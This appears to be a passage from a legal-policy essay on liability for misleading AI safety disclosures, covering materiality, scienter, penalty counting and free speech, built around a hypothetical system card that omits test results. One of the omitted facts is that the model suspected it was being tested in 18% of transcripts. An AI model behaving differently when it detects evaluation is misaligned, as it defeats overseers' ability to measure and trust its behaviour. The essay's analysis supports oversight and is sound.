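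Anthropic must now certify its annual and quarterly reports in this way, but section 302 does not cover a system card on a website. A developer could adopt a similar certificate for its cards, with the head of testing confirming that the summary reflects every run. A false certificate would be strong evidence of scienter, while honest ones would give executives a good reason to rely on their staff. However, signing could become routine, with each person signing because the others have.

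Directors have a related duty under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), managers at the ice cream maker Blue Bell had received reports of listeria in its factories, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Three people died in the outbreak. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors on the company's behalf for failing to make a good-faith effort to set up such a system. An AI developer's board that never asked for safety results would be in a similar position.

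Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, added by SB 53, bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people in the company with power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the frontier law. A large developer must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, update them monthly, and share their reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

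A company may release several models in a quarter. An objection sent through this channel a week before a launch might not reach the directors until customers had used the model for months. But it would reach them eventually, and they could not then leave a misleading model card online and claim that nobody had told them.

### The three rules in the worked case

The choice of rule makes little difference to a fraud claim over the weaker tools, because the signatories knew about them, but it could decide a claim over the other three gaps.

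| Undisclosed fact | People behind the statement | Inference that somebody senior knew | Sum of employees' knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run above the threshold | Counts if a signatory was reckless about the annex, or a tester who supplied the wording knew it was misleading | Plausible if the company normally tells senior staff about crossed thresholds | Known |
| Weaker tools | Known | No inference needed | Known |
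| Suspicion of a test in 18% of transcripts | Counts only if somebody who knew the figure helped to prepare the card | Weak, unless earlier models had made this a prominent concern | Known |
| Written objection | Counts only if its author or a recipient helped to prepare or approve the card | Depends on how senior the author and recipient were | Known |

The last column shows that the company knew four facts, but not that anybody realized the card was misleading without them. That would not be enough for a knowing false claim under SAIC's case, and a court would probably want at least one person with scienter before it found fraud. The column is much more damaging if the company had a duty to give regulators complete information, because it could have answered correctly by asking its own staff. *Deutsche Wohnen* supports this in the EU, where a regulator need not show that management knew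 of a breach.

The company's position could also change soon after publication. The testers would probably read the published card, and one of them might notice that it omitted the run above the threshold. That tester would then know both what the card said and why it was misleading. This would not prove that the company intended to deceive anyone when it published the card. But if the tester told a signatory, and the sales team kept sending the card to customers with the signatory's approval, the company could no longer rely on the signatory's earlier ignorance.

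## Whether omissions that are minor alone can be actionable together

The company in the worked case could offer a separate excuse for each of the four facts it left out. A claimant might reply that a court should judge the omissions together. Judging them together could mean four different things, each of which requires different proof.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Role of knowledge |
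|---|---|---|
| The gaps make the document misleading | A reasonable reader of the whole document would come away with a false belief | Depends on the law the claimant uses |
| The gaps are material together | The missing facts would jointly have affected a reasonable reader's judgment, even if none would have done so alone | Depends on the law the claimant uses |
| The gaps are evidence of knowledge | The gaps favour the developer too consistently to be accidents | The claimant is using the gaps to prove it |
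| Each gap is a separate violation | The law counts omissions, not documents or statements | May affect the size of the penalty |

### What the whole document tells a reader

In 1945 the publisher of a magazine called *Facts* advertised a "puzzle contest" with a first prize of $10,000. The puzzles were easy, and 35,000 of the 90,000 people who sent in answers solved the whole first set. The publisher planned to break any remaining ties with an essay competition, but mentioned this only once, in small type, about halfway through the ninth rule. It also led readers to think they could win by paying $3, when the real minimum was $9.

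In *Donaldson v. Read Magazine, Inc.* (1948), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that people could have discovered the truth by studying the advertisement's text closely. It still upheld a finding of fraud, because an advertisement can be "completely misleading although every sentence separately considered is literally true".

The FTC (1983) takes the same approach to consumer claims. In its policy statement on deception, it said it judges an advertisement's net impression by looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately." It warned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

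Investors can make this argument too. Wherehouse Entertainment sold bonds that let holders demand their money back after certain takeovers, unless a majority of the "Independent Directors" approved the deal. By the time of a takeover, all but one of the ordinary directors counted as independent, and their legal duty was to the shareholders. They approved a buyout that left the bonds worth about half their face value, and the company refused to repay the bondholders. The trial judge saw nothing misleading because everything Wherehouse had told the bondholders was literally true. In *McMahan & Company v. Wherehouse Entertainment, Inc* (1990), the Second Circuit rejected this "atomistic" reading and sent the case back because a jury could find that the statements had misled investors when "taken together and in context".

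Judge Sand dissented, pointing out that Wherehouse had fully disclosed the directors' power to waive the right and that the buyers were sophisticated financial institutions. An AI developer could make a similar argument about safety researchers who know how testing works, but not about most of its customers.

English judges have long treated deceit the same way. i-law's *Deceit The Lie of the Law* quotes Lord Halsbury, who said that a person who intentionally gives a false impression "by a number of statements" has made a false representation, even if nobody can show that any one of them is untrue.

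In the worked case, most readers of the card would conclude that the company had tested its model properly and found nothing worrying. At least three of the four missing facts undercut that impression. But reading the document as a whole can also help a developer. In *Halperin v. Ebanker usa.com* (2002), the Second Circuit considered statements and omissions together and treated cautionary language as relevant to whether they could mislead an investor. A prominent warning about the limits of the tests might have made the company's summary acceptable.

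### When courts take the gaps one at a time

The best precedent for developers concerns a drug trial. In June 2008 the drug companies Elan and Wyeth issued a press release whose headline called the results of a 240-patient trial of an Alzheimer's treatment "encouraging". The companies disclosed that the drug had missed its main targets and that the good results came from a subgroup analysis carried out afterwards. Six weeks later they presented the full results, and the price of Elan's US-traded securities fell by 42% the next day. An investor complained that the press release had left out nine facts, including that three patients who took the drug had died and that higher doses had brought no extra benefit.

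In *Kleinman v. Elan Corp., plc* (2013), the Second Circuit went through these facts and decided that the release did not need to include any of them to avoid misleading investors. For example, the companies did not have to disclose that higher doses worked no better, because they had said nothing on that subject.

The court quoted *McMahan* with approval, so it accepted that true statements can mislead in context. Elan won because the press release already contained the most important bad news and warned that further analysis might be less favourable. The company in the worked case disclosed neither the bad news nor any such warning.

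The Second Circuit still examines challenged statements individually. In a case against the fitness company Peloton, the Second Circuit (2025) agreed that most of the statements were not actionable but revived claims over three others. It later considered Gap's risk warnings and an optimistic remark on an earnings call separately, and investors lost on both, according to A&O Shearman's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action Against Clothing Retailer*. These rulings are compatible with *McMahan* because, although context can make a true statement misleading, the claimant still has to identify a statement that it makes misleading.

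Developers can therefore argue that pure omissions do not become half-truths just because there are many of them. A developer that says nothing bearing on ten subjects has told no half-truths about them. In *Peek v Gurney* (1873), Lord Cairns said in the House of Lords that non-disclosure, "however morally censurable", could not support a claim for misrepresentation unless it made what the defendant had said false. *Macquarie* similarly limits investors' claims.

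Few system cards are narrow enough for that argument to apply. The broader a developer's assurances, the more facts can contradict them. The solar manufacturer JinkoSolar described in a prospectus the measures it took to comply with environmental rules, but left out serious, ongoing pollution problems. In *Meyer v. JinkoSolar Holding Co.* (2014), the Second Circuit held that this omission made the description misleading. A developer that lists its safeguards in a card runs the same risk if it knows that they keep failing and leaves that out.

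### Adding up small errors

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) tells companies to consider each misstatement separately and then all of them together. It sets out the views of the agency's staff and is not a binding rule. The staff rejected any fixed percentage as the test of materiality, although many companies had assumed that an error of less than 5% was immaterial. Suppose a company with a true profit of $100 million makes four errors of $2 million, each of which increases its reported profit. Each error is 2% of the true profit, but together they overstate it by 8%.

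The SEC staff also restricted the use of one error to offset another. If a company materially overstates its revenue, the error remains material even if the company overstates its expenses by the same amount and reports the correct profit. A small error may also be material because of what it hides, for instance if it turns a loss into a reported profit. Similarly, a system card could misstate a score by a small amount that moves the model from just above a safety threshold to just below it.

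The bulletin is about financial statements, where a company can add up errors because they are in dollars. A bad test run and an employee's objection have no common unit, but a court could still consider the gaps in a card one at a time and then together, as judges already do with evidence that prosecutors withhold. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), a U.S. Supreme Court majority held that judges must look at the cumulative effect of all the withheld evidence that would have helped the defendant. It made prosecutors responsible for gauging that effect because only they can know what they have not disclosed.

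An AI developer has the same advantage over its readers. But it has no general duty to disclose, unlike prosecutors, who must disclose such evidence under the Constitution. *Kyles* can help a court decide whether a card's omissions matter together, but not whether the developer had to disclose the omitted facts.

### The odds in the worked case

A calculation shows how four minor facts can be material together. Suppose a business customer reads the card and thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, which is odds of 5 to 95. Suppose also that each of the four facts is 1.5 times as likely to occur if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the customer should multiply the odds by 1.5 on learning each fact. After one fact, the odds are

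(5 ÷ 95) × 1.5 ≈ 0.079,

which is a probability of 0.079 ÷ 1.079, or about 7%. After all four, they are

(5 ÷ 95) × 1.5⁴ ≈ 0.266,

or about 21%. If this customer would reject any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, none of the facts would change the decision alone, but all four together certainly would. So would any two of them, which raise the chance to almost 11%.

This calculation assumes that the facts are independent, meaning that once you know whether the model is dangerous, learning one fact doesn't change how likely the others are. That assumption may well be wrong. If the employee objected only because of the run above the threshold, someone who already knew about the run would learn little from the objection.

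| How the facts are related | Odds multiply by | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| All four are independent | 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06 | 21% |
| The objection only repeats the news of the bad run | 1.5³ ≈ 3.38 | 15% |
| The facts overlap heavily, so each one after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.1 | 1.5 × 1.1³ ≈ 2.00 | 9.5% |
| The last three add nothing to the first | 1.5 | 7% |

With heavy overlap, the customer would still buy the model, and the company could argue that even the four omissions together were immaterial.

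Facts can also reinforce each other. A model that crosses the threshold when testers have weak tools is more worrying than one that crosses it only when they have the best tools. If those two facts together multiplied the odds by 4 instead of 2.25, and the other two were independent, the chance would rise to about 32%.

The claimant must also count any reassuring facts that the company left out. Two such facts, each dividing the odds by 1.5, would bring the 21% back down to almost 11%. This is consistent with the SEC staff's view that an offsetting error can't cure an error that is material on its own, because none of these omissions is material on its own.

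Nobody could measure the 1.5, and a court would not ask a jury to multiply odds. Even if the company's lawyers showed that each of the four facts makes little difference alone, that would not prove that they make little difference together.

### Gaps that all favour the speaker

A series of gaps can also be evidence of what a developer knew. In the 1990s some companies deliberately kept accounting errors below a percentage limit and then called them immaterial, according to a speech by the SEC's chairman quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*. The SEC staff responded that intent does not make a small misstatement material, but may be significant evidence that the misstatement is material. Managers who deliberately adjust a figure presumably think readers will care about it.

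Often nobody has written down why a fact is missing, so the claimant has to rely on which way the gaps point. If innocent omissions were as likely to hurt a developer's image as to help it, the chance that four of them would all help is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16,

or about 6%. For ten omissions, it is 1 in 1,024. These are the chances of seeing such a pattern if the gaps were accidental. They are not the chances that the gaps were accidental, which also depend on how likely the developer was to deceive anyone in the first place.

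Four gaps in a single card are weaker evidence than this suggests, because they may have one cause. For example, a hurried editor who cut everything except the headline scores would remove all four facts at once. The SEC staff likewise treated trivial errors from routine processes more leniently than errors that senior managers knew about and left in place to improve reported earnings.

A developer that leaves the same kind of result out of five safety disclosures in a row can't easily claim an oversight, particularly if outside researchers objected to the first omission. In *Donaldson*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the publisher had run similar contests before, so it knew from the start that essays would decide who won. Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally allows a party to use someone's earlier wrongs to show knowledge, intent or the absence of a mistake, but not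 to show bad character. *Tellabs* also requires judges to consider all the allegations about a defendant's state of mind together.

California's suit against OpenAI could involve this kind of evidence, because the state says the company publicly reported only 27 of more than 80 incidents. The omissions would be weak evidence of intent if the unreported incidents resembled the reported ones, but stronger evidence if OpenAI's monitoring had missed most of them, because those incidents would contradict its assurance of constant oversight.

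Developers can fairly object that people who know the outcome will see patterns in omissions that happened by chance. Suppose a long system card should cover 200 details, and the developer innocently omits each with a probability of 5%. It will leave out about ten. If half of all such omissions happen to make the developer look better, there is about a 74% chance that a hostile reader will find at least four that do.

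This is a good reason not to let claimants choose their examples after the event. A fairer method is to decide what the card should have covered, then count all the gaps and how many of them help the developer. Five out of ten wouldn't suggest a pattern, but nine or more would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

Courts already resist some arguments from hindsight. In *Kleinman*, the Second Circuit refused to treat the 42% fall in price as evidence that the earlier press release was false. It said that such a fall tends to show, at most, that the new information was material.

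Honest people can also produce one-sided omissions. A team that believes its model is safe may dismiss a bad run as a fluke but accept good runs without checking them. Its honest belief would be a defence to fraud, but a claimant could use the pattern of omissions to argue that the team was negligent.

### Scheme liability after *Lorenzo*

Investors and the SEC can also challenge a series of misleading acts under the two parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), an investment banker emailed investors false statements that his boss had supplied. Under the earlier *Janus* decision, only someone who "makes" a statement can be liable for it under Rule 10b-5(b), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lies and Schemes*. Lorenzo argued that he had not made the statements, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that he could still be liable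 for a scheme because he had knowingly sent them out with intent to defraud.

If the company in the worked case were publicly listed, a sales director who knew about the run above the threshold might be liable for sending the card to investors, even if the director had no part in writing it. In a scheme claim, a court is also more likely to consider a whole course of conduct, such as a card, a briefing and a series of emails.

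Lorenzo objected that claimants would avoid the limits on claims about statements "merely by relabeling the claims", as Sidley's *The SEC’s Enforcement Action Against Lorenzo* (2019) reports. Before the *Lorenzo* decision, several appeals courts had not allowed scheme claims based only on misstatements or omissions, and NYU's *Lorenzo v. SEC* noted that the ruling might affect those precedents. But in *SEC v. Rio Tinto* (2022), the Second Circuit held that a scheme still requires something beyond misstatements and omissions, such as spreading them. An investor in that circuit could not turn four gaps in a card into a scheme just by labeling them that way. Evidence that staff had hidden the failed run from outside evaluators would support the claim much more.

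A scheme claim under Rule 10b-5 also requires scienter. If the four omissions in the worked case were innocent, there was no scheme, however misleading the card was.

### One violation or four?

When a law caps the penalty for each violation, the maximum total depends on what counts as one violation. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), the government fined a man $10,000 for every foreign bank account involved in his deficient reports. The total was $2.72 million, according to NAAG, an association of state attorneys general, so the government counted 272 violations. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that each deficient report is one violation with a maximum penalty of $10,000, "not a cascade of such penalties" for each account, according to Ballotpedia's *Bittner v. United States*. The ruling applies only to non-wilful violations.

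In a case about misdescribed houses, English prosecutors instead brought separate charges for each buyer. A builder had shown two buyers a picture and a show house that differed from the homes it built. Estates Gazette's *Lewin v Barratt Homes Ltd* reports that the builder faced eight charges, four for each buyer, split equally between false statements and misleading ones. If a regulator could count violations in a system card this way, the total would grow with the number of customers who read it.

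California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but does not specify how to count violations. Its wording suggests that the count depends on the type of breach. If the company in the worked case failed to publish a "compliant document", *Bittner* would support treating the whole card as one violation. If it made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, the natural unit is the statement, and the card contains two. It states that testing found "no meaningful uplift" and that the risk is low. The state could try to count each of the four omitted facts as a separate violation.

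| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Misleading statements | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Omitted facts | 4 | $4 million | $10 million |

The totals for New York and Illinois use the higher maximum penalty of $3 million for every violation after the first. Courts might instead reserve that maximum for a developer that breaks the law again after being penalized.

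The drawback of counting documents is that after a developer leaves one important fact out of a card, further omissions do not raise the maximum. In California, a judge could still impose a larger part of the $1 million for a card with several serious gaps, because the amount depends on severity. Counting omitted facts would let the state's lawyers raise the maximum by splitting one omission into several. They could, for example, divide the weaker tools into an older prompt, a missing search tool and a shorter time limit. Counting statements avoids this and fits the ban's wording, but a developer that repeated its claim in an interview and a press release could owe up to $1 million for each repetition.

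## Which standard of knowledge should apply

Legislators have to decide what a developer must have known to be liable for a false or incomplete safety disclosure, however courts count violations. Their choice affects who wins in court, how much developers publish, and how hard they look for safety problems.

### Five positions

A legislature that wanted to protect developers as much as possible would penalize them only for statements they knew were false or misleading. New York's legislators took this position in the first version of the RAISE Act, but later deleted "knowingly". The main attraction of this standard is that companies are not treated as liars for making mistakes.

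The next position adds recklessness, and its best-known defence comes from libel law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that public officials can't win damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court feared that people who had to pay for honest errors would keep quiet about things that were true, and someone could argue that safety researchers would do the same.

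California, New York and Illinois now apply a standard close to negligence, with an exception for honest and reasonable statements. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology.

A stricter law would hold developers liable for every materially misleading statement unless they corrected it promptly. No prominent participant in the debate over system cards seems to advocate this. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability when advanced AI causes harm, which is separate from liability for statements. Under a similar safe harbour in California's libel law, a newspaper that prints a proper correction within three weeks of a demand generally owes only the claimant's provable financial losses.

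Finally, the law could apply different standards depending on the statement, the audience and the remedy, as the Restatement (Second) of Torts already does. Under the Restatement, a fraudulent speaker owes damages to a wide range of people, while a careless one owes them only to a limited group. Under section 552C, a seller who innocently misleads a buyer owes only the difference in value between what the buyer gave up and what the buyer received.

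### Does stricter liability make companies say less?

People who oppose strict liability argue that a developer that publishes many claims will get some wrong however careful it is, that a strict rule makes it pay for those mistakes, and that it can avoid paying by saying nothing. The first two premises are hard to dispute. The last is true only if the law lets the developer stay silent. Under SB 53 a large developer has to summarize its risk assessments, so it can't escape liability by leaving biological risks out of the report. But its chief executive doesn't have to discuss catastrophic risk on a podcast, and the ban on misleading statements covers what he says there. A strict rule would probably lead executives to say less about risk in such interviews.

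The best evidence on this question comes from securities law. In 1999, the Ninth Circuit's *Silicon Graphics* ruling changed the required state of mind in the western states only, which made companies there harder to sue. Four finance researchers compared 467 of those companies with 467 similar ones elsewhere, from four years before the ruling to four years after. Class actions fell by 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than in other circuits. According to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019), the two groups had issued earnings forecasts about equally often before the ruling. Three years later, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. The gap began to close after the Supreme Court made the pleading standard more uniform in 2007.

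So companies said less when liability became weaker, which is the opposite of what opponents of strict liability predict. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Houston, Lin and colleagues, reports that the effect was concentrated in forecasts of bad news. A company that fears a lawsuit over hidden bad news has a reason to announce it early, and that reason weakens when lawsuits become harder to win. The technology crash of 2000 hit many western companies soon after the ruling, and the study's matching may not have removed the crash's effects, but the change after 2007 makes the crash a less likely explanation.

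Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, found the reverse. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder to sue managers on a company's behalf by requiring shareholders to ask the board's permission first. Companies incorporated in those states then issued earnings forecasts about 12% more often than companies elsewhere, wrote discussions of their results that were about 7% longer, and made about 8% more voluntary announcements. They disclosed more good news and more bad news, and their forecasts became more precise. The increase came mainly from companies in unpredictable businesses, whose honest forecasts were most likely to look misleading later. The 12% figure comes from only the last five states to change their laws, because the forecast data began in 1998.

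Robinson, Skinner and Wang describe two fears that help reconcile these results. Managers disclose more when they fear a lawsuit over an omission, and less when they fear one over a statement that later proves wrong. A developer has both fears. Its test results are as uncertain as any earnings forecast, so a law that penalized only wrong statements would encourage it to say less. Also penalizing the omission of required results would remove much of the benefit of silence. But both studies measured financial disclosures, and nobody has yet run a comparable study on system cards.

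Apart from the risk of silence, weak liability can make the remaining disclosures less reliable. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism*, found that the *Silicon Graphics* ruling discouraged conservative accounting, which recognizes losses sooner than gains. *Securities law precedents, legal liability, and financial reporting quality* used a different method, classifying federal appeals court rulings from 1999 to 2021 by whether they favoured the company accused of misreporting. A Hong Kong University of Science and Technology summary (HKUST, 2026) of research on such precedents concludes that rulings for defendants can lead companies to weaken their internal controls and report more aggressively.

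A duty to disclose does little if nobody enforces it. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a public database within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (*Lancet*, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and at all for 64%. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone.

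The evidence from the car industry is less clear. In May 2014 General Motors agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty, for reporting a deadly ignition-switch defect years late. Carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States that year, more than twice the previous record. Fear of similar penalties may have led them to report defects, but the publicity and the congressional hearings may have done so too, and there was no comparison group to separate these effects.

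### The reward for not looking

If the law penalizes a developer only for disclosures it knows are false or incomplete, any test that might reveal a safety problem creates a legal risk. The developer can avoid that risk by not running the test.

Wilful blindness closes only part of this gap, because the claimant must show that somebody already strongly suspected the answer. Developers also have good reasons to test that are unrelated to liability, such as finding faults before customers do, so a knowledge rule is unlikely to stop safety testing. The tests most at risk are those that the developer doesn't need for its product but outsiders most want, such as repeating a biology test with customers' tools the week before launch.

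Negligence and strict liability both remove the legal reward, but a recklessness rule removes it only when the danger was obvious.

### Proving what only the developer knows

Outsiders seldom have the documents that would show what a developer knew. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The whistleblower protections are also narrow. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed contractors from them, although contract testers may be among those best placed to notice a misleading card. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that a good-faith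 concern is not enough to protect an employee who warns of a catastrophic risk.

Proving knowledge is harder for investors than for attorneys general. An attorney general can subpoena emails before filing suit, so a knowledge rule slows the state's work but doesn't make it impossible. An investor normally has to plead facts about the defendants' state of mind before seeing any internal documents. If lawmakers want private claimants to police system cards, they must either not require proof of knowledge or give those claimants earlier access to the evidence.

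A developer's secrecy about what it knew doesn't alone justify strict liability. Fraudsters have always hidden what they knew, and fraud law still requires proof of it. Secrecy better supports requiring the developer to explain itself once someone has shown that its safety disclosure was misleading.

### Hindsight

The main objection to a negligence standard is that juries judge a decision after they know how it turned out. Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect of this knowledge in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others read the same evidence, learned that a flood had since happened, and were asked whether the city was negligent for not taking the precaution. In the first group, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% of the second group thought the city had been negligent. Telling people to beware of hindsight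 made no significant difference.

Hindsight bias could badly hurt a developer after a disaster. If one test run in five went badly, a fluke may have seemed likely at the time and absurdly unlikely a year later. A rule requiring actual knowledge gives only partial protection, because jurors who think a danger was obvious will easily infer that somebody saw it. Strict liability avoids asking what the developer should have foreseen, but it also makes the developer pay for honest mistakes.

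Records made before the outcome help more than a judge's warning. If the testers decided in advance how many bad runs would count as a failure, the court can compare the card with that decision instead of guessing how the evidence looked at the time. For the same reason, a penalty case brought before anyone is harmed should be fairer to the developer than a damages case brought after a catastrophe.

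### What a $1 million penalty deters

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If the state has a 10% chance of detecting a misleading card and proving a single violation, the expected penalty is at most

0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

Suppose a new model will bring in $1 billion a year, of which the developer keeps 10% as profit. If leaving out a bad result lets it release the model a week earlier, it gains

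$1,000,000,000 ÷ 52 × 0.10 ≈ $1.9 million,

about 19 times the expected penalty. The table shows what would happen if lawmakers changed one feature of the system at a time.

| Change | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| None | $100,000 |
| The state must prove knowledge, and can do so in only a quarter of those cases | $25,000 |
| Audits raise the chance of detection and proof to 50% | $500,000 |
| The maximum penalty rises to $20 million | $2 million |

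Only the higher maximum makes the omission unprofitable. With a maximum of $1 million, the developer would still profit even if it were certain to be caught. By these numbers, the size of the penalty matters more than the choice between knowledge and negligence, since switching standards changes the expected cost by only $75,000. The EU's maximum penalty is much larger. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, it is €900 million, so a 10% chance of paying it has an expected cost of €90 million.

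The calculation leaves out costs that may be much larger than the penalty. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when its shares began trading. If news of a misleading card reduced that by 1%, shareholders would lose $20 billion, and a 10% chance of such a fall is an expected loss of $2 billion. A small penalty can therefore deter a listed company if it publicizes the deception and investors care about it. But the managers who choose the release date may bear little of that loss, and investors might ignore a finding that a card was merely careless. Consumer penalties could also be large, depending on how a court counts them.

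### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts both what the government can make a developer say and what it can punish the developer for saying.

The leading case on required disclosures is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could require him to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. This test is fairly easy for the government to pass, and later courts have accepted some purposes other than preventing deception.

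*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows where the easy test stops applying. A California law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and what they did about them. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the requirement. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they would reveal the company's opinions on controversial subjects and did more than describe the terms of a transaction. It applied strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, and found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. California later agreed not to enforce it. A few weeks before *X Corp.*, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful content.

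A developer could argue that SB 53 has the same fault, since it requires a developer to explain how it would recognize a catastrophic risk, and people disagree about such risks. California can reasonably answer that the reports in *X Corp.* concerned lawful speech by other people, while a biology test measures what the company's own product can do. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own thresholds. California's argument is strongest for facts such as the number of runs, the tools and the scores, and weaker if the state orders a developer to declare how dangerous AI is in general.

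Penalties for false statements also raise a constitutional problem. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states can't impose libel liability without fault, even when the victim is a private person. That rule doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a state could probably apply strict liability to a safety claim on a sales page, but probably not to a chief executive's remarks in a debate about AI policy. A law that applied strict liability to every statement would therefore be open to challenge, which is a practical reason to distinguish between audiences.

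### Audits, records and the burden of proof

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, developers would publish safety findings, possibly including the results of internal attempts to break their safeguards. The state could keep a public registry of AI incidents, similar to the registries for aviation and medicines. The report also calls for external testing and whistleblower protection. These proposals work under any standard of knowledge. They also make the choice of standard less important, because a developer that has to publish its raw findings has fewer chances to mislead anyone about them.

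Two recent assessments favour keeping disclosure central to AI regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment report on which Ziosi worked argues that SB 53 should generate evidence for later policy, and that California now needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If the law is meant to generate evidence, a knowledge standard that rewards developers for not testing would defeat that purpose.

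A developer can also honestly disclose weak precautions in its card. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. No standard of knowledge can fix that, since the developer has told the truth. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* accepts that the public mostly has to trust developers, but doubts that policymakers could yet design good standards. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed government-backed checks. Developers would also send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their research, and report material changes within four business days.

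Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California is building a market for them. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both bills, said that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. That danger would grow if a clean audit automatically proved that a developer had acted reasonably, because developers would look for lenient auditors.

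Federal proposals might settle some of this. The White House accord signed in September commits companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it has no penalties and doesn't specify what an auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The draft Great American AI Act covers transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. It would also restrict state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought its sweeping limits on state law would make it harmful on balance.

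Lawmakers could do a lot by shifting part of the burden of proof to developers. Once the state showed that a statement was materially misleading, the developer would have to prove that it had investigated reasonably and believed the statement. SB 53 may already work this way, but its text isn't explicit, and a short amendment would remove the doubt. A developer that took care should be able to produce the evidence easily.

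Shifting the burden of proof works only if that evidence exists. SB 53's duty to keep unredacted documents probably doesn't cover a test run that never reached a draft. A better rule would require the developer to keep records of every test cited in a system card, including the model version, the tools, the result of each run, the reviewers' names and the reasons for discarding anything. This would create some paperwork, and lawyers would teach staff to write blander notes. But a missing note would hurt the developer's case, so the developer would gain less by stopping staff from writing things down.

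Together, these arguments favour a graded scheme. A regulator could order a correction without proving fault, since correcting a false sentence is hardly a punishment. Civil penalties would require negligence, which the developer would have to disprove, and the maximum penalty would need to be far higher than $1 million. Claims for large investment losses would require recklessness, and prison would require knowledge. Liability for statements in public debate would require at least recklessness, consistent with *Sullivan*.

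The scheme's weakness is its complexity. Lawyers would argue over whether an interview was marketing, and developers would rewrite facts as opinions to get a more lenient standard. A single negligence rule would be easier to apply and would provide much of the same benefit. Strict liability with a safe harbour is simpler still, but a developer could publish a reassuring model card for launch day and quietly correct it a week later, after customers had committed. The safe harbour would have to exclude deliberate falsehoods, require a correction as prominent as the original claim, and count the time allowed for correction from when the company's testers noticed the mistake, even if no outsider had complained.

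### What each position decides in the worked case

The table shows when the company in the worked case would be liable for each gap, assuming that the omission made the card materially misleading and that the company is responsible for what the signatories knew.

| Position | Run above the threshold | Weaker tools | Suspicion of a test in 18% of transcripts | Written objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
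| Knowing falsehood | Only if they avoided the annex on purpose | If they knew the gap would mislead | No | No |
| Recklessness | If they had reason to expect a bad result | If the risk of misleading readers was obvious | Probably not | No |
| Negligence with a good-faith exception | Probably, unless somebody competent had checked it | Yes, unless the difference seemed small | If a careful developer would have asked | If a careful developer would have heard about it |
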